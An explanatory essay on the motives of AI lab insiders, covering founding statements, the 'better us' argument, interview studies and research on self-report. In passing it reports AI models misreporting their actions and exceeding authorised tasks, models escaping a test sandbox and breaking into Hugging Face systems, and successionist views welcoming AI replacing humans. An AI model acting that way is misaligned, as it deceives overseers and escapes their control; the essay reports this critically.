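# Why AI insiders build advanced AI, and how their motives affect safety decisions

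## Who builds advanced AI, and why do their motives matter?

A small number of companies, known as AI labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their insiders (current or former employees, executives, founders and board members) say that the technology could do catastrophic damage. In July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down at that point, and their companies kept building.

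Some people in the AI industry are as puzzled as outsiders by those who build a technology they fear. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, an open letter of August 2026, that he could not understand why anyone who expects AI to wipe out most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. Possible motives include public spirit, curiosity, money, rivalry and fear that someone worse will get there first. Which of these motives drive the labs affects how far anyone should trust them to stop when they should.

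### Five labs and their founding purposes

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote that its mission was to "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". He also put it more briefly as "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". IBTimes UK reported that he compared the company to the Apollo moon programme. DeepMind joined Google in 2014.

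OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever promised to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a return. They admitted that human-level AI might harm society as much as help it. Within days, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would get to define a good outcome, and said that removing a financial incentive does not by itself stop things from going wrong (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015).

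Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and at least nine colleagues went with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. In the company's funding announcement (Anthropic, 2021), Amodei described research "that will let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would deploy for people's benefit. Anthropic presented itself as a safety company, but from the start it also meant to advance the technology.

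Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). He suggested that an AI's own curiosity would make it safer than programmed morality would (Dezeen, *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*). By February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX was buying xAI, a deal Axios described as a test of his hold over investors (*SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, 2026).

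Meta was already a large, established company when it joined the contest to build advanced AI. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs (superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability). In a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed, he committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". Weeks later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he told the public that the aim was to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", whereas rivals, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work.

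Founding statements can also help attract researchers and money. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they hoped their goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field", which is a recruiting pitch. Anthropic's statement announced a $124 million investment and ended by inviting job applications. The founders' stated purpose may be sincere, but it would have been useful to them even if it were not.

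### Safety decisions, and who takes them

A safety decision is a choice about whether to train, test, delay, release or disclose an AI model, or how much to spend on its safety. OpenAI made one in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Test scores can't settle such a trade-off, so somebody has to judge how much deception is too much and what a delay is worth.

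The chief executive and a few senior colleagues usually decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's 2023 rules let Sam Altman and his leadership team make that decision after reading reports from safety staff, though the board could reverse it, The Edge Singapore reported. By late 2025, a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, could halt a release it found unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Paul Christiano, an adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, has since joined the panel, the OpenAI Foundation announced.

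Zuckerberg wrote in his August letter that the heads of all the leading labs have "extensive authority over model releases". He said Meta's independent directors would now approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. He also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled. His control gives him a large say in who the directors are, so the new rule binds him less than it would bind a hired chief executive.

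### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is hard because developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they learn how a system behaves mostly by testing it. A system's goals can diverge from the intended ones in ways that appear only once it has more ability or more freedom to act. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety at Google, wrote in a comment on the July statement that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters (copied from the statement's website in *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir, 2026).

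In the weeks before the statement, for example, two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

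Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing better AI systems, so that progress accelerates. Part of this is already happening. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase. Nicholas Joseph, who leads base model training there, commented when he signed the statement that the models take on more of the design and analysis of experiments every month. The worry is that a model with a hidden fault may pass it on to a successor it helps build, with fewer people in a position to notice.

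Zuckerberg argued that a lab will inevitably fall behind its rivals if it refuses to let its AI spend a good deal of computing power on improving itself. He imagined a system that learned to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt. A lab with 2 per cent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200 units, against 98 for everybody else. If he is right, the choice of when to hand research over to AI may be the most important safety decision a lab ever makes, and the lab would make it under the greatest pressure to hurry.

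### Stated reason, incentive and motive

A stated reason is the explanation a person gives for acting. An incentive is a reward or penalty in the person's situation, such as shares, status or the threat of falling behind. A motive is what in fact leads the person to act, whether or not they know it.

Suppose a bookkeeper stays at the office late every Thursday. The reason he gives his family, and may believe himself, is that the accounts have to close that night. His incentive is the extra pay after six o'clock. But he actually stays because the office is quieter than his home. His family could learn this only by seeing what he does when something changes. If the firm stops the extra pay and he still stays, he was not staying for the money. If the accounts move to Monday and he still stays on Thursday, he was not staying for the work either.

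Arguments about AI often treat an incentive as proof of a motive. The online essay Keep the Future Human argues that companies pursue artificial general intelligence, or AGI, because it could replace workers one for one in a world economy of about $100 trillion, and that most of them avoid saying so in public. It cites, among other evidence, OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". This shows that the financial incentive is very large, but not that it motivates any particular founder. Zuckerberg, for one, predicts that AI will lead to more employment over time.

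A lab's stated reasons for building advanced AI are more useful when the lab also says what would make it stop. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a post on an online forum, asks labs to say publicly why they are building something they consider dangerous and which observations would change their minds. For example, if a lab says it builds AGI only because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, that implies it should stop if the rival disappears. One commenter also wanted labs to separate their altruistic reasons from personal ones, such as a leader's wish for life-extending technology to arrive in time to benefit them.

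### Does character matter more than rules?

Motives matter most where no rule dictates the decision. In a 2024 open letter covered by The Hill, a group of AI insiders wrote that whistleblower protections, which concern illegal acts, were of little use to them because many AI risks were not yet regulated. The law has changed since then. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

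California's law makes large developers publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but it lets them write the rules themselves. OpenAI's managers therefore keep a separate set of rules for the most serious dangers. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, this set covers cases where the company's practice goes beyond what the law requires. Safety practices the law doesn't require last only as long as the people in charge want them to. Officials do sometimes overrule a lab. In mid-2026, the US government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Nolan describes that period as having few rules and little transparency.

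Motives also matter because so few people make the decisions. Among ten thousand shopkeepers, the greedy and the scrupulous roughly average out, but when one chief executive and a panel of four decide, a single person's vanity or courage can determine the outcome.

Many people in and around the industry think this view gives motives too much weight. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI commented on the July statement that competition by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. His point implies that a cautious leader must either speed up or lose ground to a less cautious rival, so the leading company will be one that races, whoever founded it. The remedy would then be law. Legislators who sponsored three state laws on advanced AI called for urgency in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), describing the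 recent incidents as a warning shot.

Zuckerberg gives another reason not to rely on good character. He wrote that hoping an enlightened absolute power will provide for everyone has a poor historical record, so it is safer to spread superintelligence widely and let people and institutions check one another. The newsletter Platformer replied that he had turned a question about controlling AI systems into one about who owns them.

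There is a strong case that incentives shape what AI labs do, but the labs have at least some room to choose. If competition decided everything, OpenAI would have released Astra in October. Knowing the motives of the people who build AI also helps in writing good rules, because a fine that will deter someone who wants money may do little to deter someone convinced that building advanced AI first will save millions of lives.

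### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so any account of one rests on inference from what people say and do.

Self-report includes interviews, essays, open letters and public comments. It gives the only direct view of how people understand their own reasons, and it is stronger evidence when it runs against the speaker's interest. Swante Scholz of Google signed the July statement and wrote of worrying that the company was feeding a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, by akrolsmir's count, which suggests that some of them thought being identified could hurt them. Self-report is unreliable when people aren't fully truthful or are mistaken about themselves.

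Private records are emails, diary entries and messages not written for the public. They usually become public through leaks or lawsuits, such as Musk's against OpenAI. These records show what people said when they had less reason to protect their image. But people also flatter, bargain and boast in private, and each side in a lawsuit quotes the lines that help it. Zuckerberg's 2025 memo falls between private and public, since he wrote it for a large staff and could expect it to leak.

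A lab's commitment to safety is harder to fake when keeping it means losing time, money or position. OpenAI lost a planned launch when it shelved Astra, but it made that decision in the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, when concern for safety and fear of another scandal would both have been reasons to do so. It is also hard to say how much OpenAI and Anthropic gave up by pausing training after their models took unauthorised actions in tests, because Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were working on more powerful models at the same time. Such decisions can show how much a lab is willing to lose, but they don't establish its motives.

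Employees who leave or dissent can suffer personal losses. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, although Amodei had signed the request for tools to slow AI two months earlier. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon to be billionaires or worth tens of millions. With that much wealth at stake, employees give up far more money by leaving before their shares vest, or become theirs, than by leaving afterward. Those who leave are also unrepresentative of employees as a whole, and those who stay silent may agree with the company, have doubts or be afraid to speak.

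Eleven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a company devoted to safer AI. Strong convictions about safety could explain their decision, as could an ambition to have their own lab, and the same people could easily have had both motives. Messages from the time might help show how much each motive mattered, as would any later occasion when Anthropic's principles cost it money.

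## What reasons do the builders give?

Insiders' stated reasons for building advanced AI fall into seven types: benefit to humanity, scientific curiosity, inevitability, the "better us" argument, national advantage, securing one's own future, and the view that AI may rightly succeed humans. Many insiders hold several at once. The reasons differ most in how much danger they can excuse. Someone who builds AI to cure disease ought to stop if catastrophe seems likely enough to outweigh the cures, but someone who thinks the technology will arrive whatever anyone does has no such stopping point.

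### Seven types of reason

Dario Amodei made the fullest case for AI's benefit to humanity in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words published in October 2024. He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. Anyone who believes that will expect delay to mean more deaths, and will find caution harder to defend than outsiders do. Amodei wrote the essay partly in response to critics who had called him a "doomer", a person who expects AI to end in disaster.

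Insiders mention scientific curiosity less often in public. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, why he continued research he expected governments to misuse. Hinton, then at Google, replied that he could give the usual arguments but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", the New Yorker reported. When he left Google in 2023, he gave the New York Times a different reason, saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

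That excuse is the argument from inevitability. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) quoted an unusually blunt version from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Not every builder agrees. When Sun asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether AI would leave many people permanently poor and powerless, he said it was "basically a societal choice".

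The "better us" argument starts from the same belief that advanced AI is coming, but treats who builds it as decisive. These claims are in tension, because careful builders can't improve the course of technology if everything that matters about it is fixed. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to believe that advanced AI is certain to arrive but that its builders can still affect what it is like.

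Sam Altman appealed to national advantage in the Washington Post in July 2024, writing that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was no third option. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who now campaigns for limits on AI, objected on a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He argued that people who fear AI is uncontrollable imagine China building a controllable version as soon as the United States slows down. China would be building the same uncontrollable technology, he said, and its rulers care about control above all. Amodei gave a partial answer in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that democracies with a clear lead could use some of it to learn how their AI models work before building stronger ones. This answer holds only if the leader actually uses its lead that way.

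Insiders usually attribute the wish to secure one's own future to other people. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people feel they will have few chances to make money once AI does most work. He said some therefore take jobs they find distasteful, and that "many people are just cogs in the machine". In San Francisco this idea is known as the "permanent underclass". The theory is that when machines replace human labour, everyone will be stuck in the economic class they are in at the time, so people need to get rich before then.

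The view that AI may rightly succeed humans is the most unsettling of the seven, because people who hold it do not see the loss of human control as a harm. Richard Sutton, who led a DeepMind research office in Canada until 2023, defended it that year in a talk called *AI Succession*, urging people to prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. Elon Musk and others who have argued with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, say he dismisses efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Page has not set out this view in public.

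### The "better us" argument, premise by premise

Anthropic is the lab that relies on this argument most openly. It describes its position as "a calculated bet" in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, copied out. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the passage runs, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

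1. Powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whether or not we build it.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than whoever would take our place, and we will stay that way.
4. Building it ourselves lets us do good that we could not do from outside.
5. That good outweighs the harm we do by adding another competitor.

Nobody can test directly whether AI would arrive on schedule without a given lab. Sun told the 80,000 Hours podcast, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, that DeepMind was running out of money in its early years because no venture capitalist would back scientists with no business plan. It survived when Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it because he personally believed human-level AI was possible. A handful of individuals probably could have changed the timing in 2010. One lab's departure would change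 far less now that several others are close behind. The idea that AI would arrive on schedule without any one lab may have become true partly because so many people acted on it. Individual researchers face the same uncertainty about their own effect. One machine-learning specialist, who gave up advancing AI abilities roughly ten years ago, has written that it is really hard to estimate how much difference stopping made.

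Observers can check whether it matters who builds AI, at least for ordinary decisions, by comparing how different labs respond to the same customer or test result. Sun pointed out that Anthropic declines to sell to Chinese companies, although such sales would be profitable, because Amodei believes authoritarian governments should not have the most capable models. Observers can't yet make this comparison for the case people fear most, a system much more capable than humans. If no lab knows how to align such a system, a careful lab that builds one first may fare no better than a careless one.

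The claim to be more careful than rivals is the most testable of the five, because people can see whether labs keep their promises. But the test depends on agreeing what counts as careful. The commenter kouteiheika scoffed at Anthropic's talk of safety because the company works with the US defence department and the contractor Palantir, and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would monopolise AI. Anthropic could reply that limiting how customers use its models is part of being careful.

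Rival founders can also use the same argument to justify starting competing labs. Musk has said that he backed OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start their own lab, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Each founder could believe that the existing labs were not good enough, and each new lab gave the others another rival to worry about. At most one of these labs can be the most careful, so most of the people who have acted on the argument must have been wrong about how careful their own lab was compared with the others.

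Anthropic makes two main claims about the good it can do by developing advanced AI itself. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, has said that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to run experiments on the most capable models. Outsiders can test this by checking which important safety findings needed a lab's private models and which came from researchers using public ones. Anthropic also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its rivals have to match its safety standards. Dubach, a blogger who worked through a dozen of Amodei's interviews, treats competition on safety as the claim the whole argument depends on. There is some evidence for it. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by the following May. But governments were pressing for such documents in the same months, so Anthropic's example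 can't be the whole explanation.

No one has measured whether the good outweighs the harm, which is the last premise. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's researchers significantly sped up AI development from the start while giving flawed safety rationales, and that the race to the top never happened. The critic who wrote it acknowledges being motivated by concern about safety-minded people helping AI labs. Anthropic argues that a safety-focused lab has to compete at the frontier to have any influence there, a defence that accepts some acceleration.

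The "better us" argument also compares building AI only with standing aside, but a worried researcher could instead spend a career working for an enforceable international limit on AI development. People who favour that course think a lab's talent and money would do more good there, and anyone who uses the argument needs a reason to disagree with them.

### What lab researchers say off the record

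Founders' essays show what lab leaders want the public to hear, but Sun has tried to learn what the staff think. Her account, recorded on Qureshi's podcast on 4 June 2026, is the richest description available of how working researchers explain themselves. She spoke off the record with researchers from the leading labs, for about an hour at a time. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. She asked how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI, and what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, who gets average grades and rarely thinks about AI, about preparing for the future. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea what to tell the 17-year-old.

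Sun then asked why they were building it. The most common answer was hope for an end to disease, very cheap goods and lives of leisure, though her sources conceded that there were harms and risks. Many also believed that somebody was going to build superintelligence regardless of what they did. People who worried about their own lab's work told themselves that rivals would continue if it stopped, and that they could at least make the product safer from within. They then reasoned that they "might as well get my bag", meaning secure a share of the money. In this account, the noble and self-interested reasons do not compete. Once people believe superintelligence is inevitable, they see no objection to taking part, and both helping and getting paid look sensible.

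A smaller number of people held what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. At a conference workshop, one man told her that while everyone else there was anxious about the fate of humans, he feared that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Another influential figure told her that he cared more about what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Sun stressed that this was not a majority view inside the labs. Qureshi suggested that much of it might be posturing and edgy humour. Sun thought this fair and agreed that some of the language, including talk of a permanent underclass, was hyperbole. She still takes the jokes seriously because she has seen people choose jobs because of them.

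Her method has strengths. According to jdahl, who wrote up her working habits, she tells sources at the outset that she isn't fishing for a quote and conducts around 25 interviews before she forms a strong opinion. According to Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy people over two and a half months for the New York Times essay on the underclass. Her sources also had less reason to flatter their employers off the record than on it, so what they told her is worth more than an official statement. But nobody else can check those remarks, and she has not published how many lab researchers she asked about motives or how she chose them. She lives among these people and hears mainly from those who are willing to talk to a journalist, so words like "common" and "niche" are her impressions and not measurements.

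### Twenty-five researchers on automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for a more formal study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which covers motive in less detail. Seven of the researchers worked at the leading labs, four had left them, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a set list of questions. The first question was what had brought the person to their research and what motivated them, but the paper concentrates on recursive self-improvement and does not report the answers.

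The study does show that the builders know about the danger, so ignorance doesn't explain why they keep building. Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Every participant from a lab took the possibility seriously and described regular discussions of it at work. One lab researcher was impressed that leaders raised these worries on their own and encouraged staff to think about them.

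Researchers at the labs mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academic participants more often expected large obstacles. One doctoral student said that raising such ideas in a university risks getting a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher suspected that academics were doubtful because they feared for their funding, while a professor attributed their doubt to an academic culture that mistakes a lack of criticism for a lack of knowledge.

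Field and colleagues give several explanations for the gap. People inside the labs have watched earlier objections fail, which is a good reason to expect more progress. Those who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab. And labs depend on investors, who reward large promises, while academics answer to sceptical reviewers. A researcher who says that advanced AI is coming anyway may therefore be reporting good evidence, repeating the shared opinion of a self-selected group, or both. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected AI to move from helping with coding towards autonomous research. The early part of that forecast has since come true, with Anthropic's models writing most of the company's code by mid-2026.

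The sample limits what can be concluded. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. Seven participants came from a search of published papers, eight from conference workshops and ten from personal contacts and recommendations, so most were probably already interested in the topic. The first author alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI model, Claude, classified participants' positions on the main questions. Only seven participants were current lab staff, so one different answer would change that group's percentages by fourteen points. The contrast between labs and universities is worth investigating, but it can't be used to estimate how many people hold each view.

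### Second-hand accounts of the chief executives

Harris, unlike Sun or Field and colleagues, claims to describe the private thoughts of the people in charge. On the same podcast, in November 2025, he read out a message from a friend who had interviewed people "at the very top" of the AI companies. The friend wrote that many of them, when pressed on their reasons, retreated into determinism, then into the inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life, and finally into the view that this would be good. Underneath, the friend saw an emotional wish to meet the most intelligent being they had ever encountered. According to the friend, they believed they would die either way, so they preferred to light the fire and see what happened.

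Harris also passed on a story about a co-founder of one of the most powerful labs, who reportedly said he would clearly accelerate even if there were a 20 per cent chance of everyone dying and an 80 per cent chance of utopia. The host, Steven Bartlett, replied that he had heard almost the same story from a friend.

This is weak evidence. Harris did not hear the executives say these things himself in the interviews he describes, and he named neither the friend nor the executives, so none of them can correct the record or explain what they meant. The friend condensed many conversations into a few striking sentences, and a reader can't tell whether one person held all of these views or several people each held one. Bartlett's story may come from the same conversation, in which case it is not independent evidence. Harris is also campaigning for people to resist the race, so he has reason to pick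 the most alarming version. But when asked about Altman, he said he thought these leaders all cared about humanity on some level, and that the logic of the race let them set aside what would happen to everyone else.

Part of Harris's account has better support. He quoted Musk's explanation for joining the race after years of warning against it, that if things went wrong he would "prefer to be there when it happens". Musk said this publicly, and his words suggest curiosity or a wish to take part more than any plan to make AI safer. Bartlett gave him credit for honesty. Sun's interviews also confirm that determinism and sympathy for machine successors exist in the industry. But she heard that sympathy from only a few people, whereas Harris's friend described it as one of the leaders' main motives.

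### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Some critics doubt that the leaders' fear is real, and see warnings that a product might end the world as a way of advertising its power. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in New Lines Magazine, says a cynic could see apocalyptic warnings as good publicity for Musk and for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, since the warnings kept their names in the press and made them look like prophets. It allows that both men might mean what they say. If fear were only a sales technique, we would expect to find that it appeared along with the products, that other companies selling AI copied it, and that insiders sound calmer in private.

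Shane Legg and Altman both called AI a grave danger before they had products to sell to the public. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But both men had, or soon would have, researchers to recruit and backers to persuade. Sun argues that an executive with little interest in safety might still claim to care about it, because many of the best researchers do and would otherwise go elsewhere. She thinks a lot of Altman's talk about safety arguably fits this pattern. The 2015 post is the best evidence that his concern was sincere, since he wrote it before he had an AI lab to staff.

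Most leaders of large technology companies took the opposite position. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. That same year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train AI models, told the New Yorker that he had never once worried about the technology. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting two years earlier to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. Exceptions included Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. On the whole, the companies with the most AI to sell talked about the danger least, which is strong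 evidence against an industry-wide campaign but weaker evidence against the idea that a small lab used fear to stand out from larger companies.

Altman's tone changed as OpenAI's business grew. In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. He may have used the fear as a tool and dropped it once he no longer needed it. He may have still been afraid but found it harder to say so because of investors and the prospect of regulation. Or he may have changed his mind as the models turned out to be more obedient than he had expected. The public record fits all three explanations, so people who judge him by his words alone will tend to confirm what they already believed about him.

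Insiders' private statements suggest that their concern about AI is not marketing. Around the end of 2023, a lab employee who had discussed the concern "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" told a journalist that it was usually genuine. Sun found that her industry sources voiced more extreme worries about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Her remark is about employment, not extinction, but it shows that speaking publicly pushed them towards optimism. She also reports that it is not unusual for lab researchers to believe there is something like a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic over such fears.

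Some leaders still speak plainly in public about AI's dangers. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Clark wrote that something was happening inside AI systems that their makers could not fully explain or predict, and that this was "inherently very scary". In 2026 Amodei wrote that evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable, and pointed to the hacking abilities of his own company's model. Such a statement advertises the model, but it also invites regulation and alarms customers. If the talk of danger was marketing, it worked on recruits and investors but failed with almost everyone else. Sun came away from a round table with AI executives convinced that years of such talk had badly damaged the industry's standing with the public.

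The best explanation is that the leading founders did fear AI, at least when they started, and have emphasized or played down that fear as it suited their labs. Their stated reasons for building AI may still not be the true ones, because a person can sincerely fear AI and misjudge what draws them to it. Psychologists have found in laboratory experiments that people often explain their own choices wrongly.

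### Why physicists stayed on the atomic bomb project

The "better us" argument is older than AI, and in one famous case its main premise turned out to be false while the work was still going on. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would make one first and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using his. Late in 1944, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he left because he no longer had a reason to be there.

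Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 1985, he recalled asking them why. They most often cited scientific curiosity, a strong urge to find out whether the calculations were right. These scientists thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives, and meant to take up the question of control once peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

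AI insiders today give curiosity, saving lives and concern for their own careers among their reasons. At Los Alamos, the same reasons were enough to keep the work going after the fear that started it was gone. An important difference is that the AI labs' rivals are real and close behind, so nobody can yet say that the fear of a worse builder has lapsed. But Los Alamos suggests that a lab would not necessarily stop if that fear lapsed.

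Rotblat's ranking of the other scientists' reasons deserves some caution, because he was writing forty years later and had himself left the project. His own case shows how little a stated reason can reveal. Before he left, he agreed not to discuss his objections with his colleagues, and the laboratory put out the story that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. She really was trapped in Poland, so his colleagues had no reason to doubt it.

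## How well can people report their own motives?

People who honestly try to explain their motives can still get them wrong, a problem psychologists have studied for half a century. This differs from concealment, as when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos knowing his reasons and agreed to hide them. If honest mistakes are common, even a frank interview with a lab founder may reveal little about what drives the lab. Experiments justify part of this worry. They show that people can miss small influences on their choices, and that a stake in a dispute can change what looks fair to them. There is much less evidence that people are ignorant of their main goals.

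### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case against self-report comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In a study presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

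In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a seemingly separate task. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of people giving the expected word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

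In a third study, students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold and rigid. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, yet most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Disliking him had made these students find his features irritating, but they said that the features had caused their dislike.

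Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their explanation is therefore right when the real cause was noticeable and sounds like a reason, and wrong when the cause was hard to notice and doesn't sound like one. A shopper who chose a pair of stockings because it was on the right can easily believe she chose it for its quality, since position doesn't sound like a reason to choose stockings.

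The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, so their results can't show how often people go wrong in ordinary life. They also relied on earlier research in which students wrote an essay against their own opinion. Students who felt free to refuse tended to move towards the view they had argued for. In one version, they then misremembered what they had thought a week before, reporting that their opinion had not changed. Many laboratories have since jointly repeated the basic essay experiment and did not find the predicted difference between students who felt free to refuse and those who did not. *When Replication Fails* (2024), a commentary by members of that project, discusses what to conclude.

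*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the deciding itself. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt smoothest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Similarly, a founder may correctly remember thinking about cures for disease on the day he decided to start a lab, without knowing why that argument seemed so strong to him then.

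### Explaining a choice they never made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that psychologists constantly cited the 1977 article but no research programme was continuing its work. In their own experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph.

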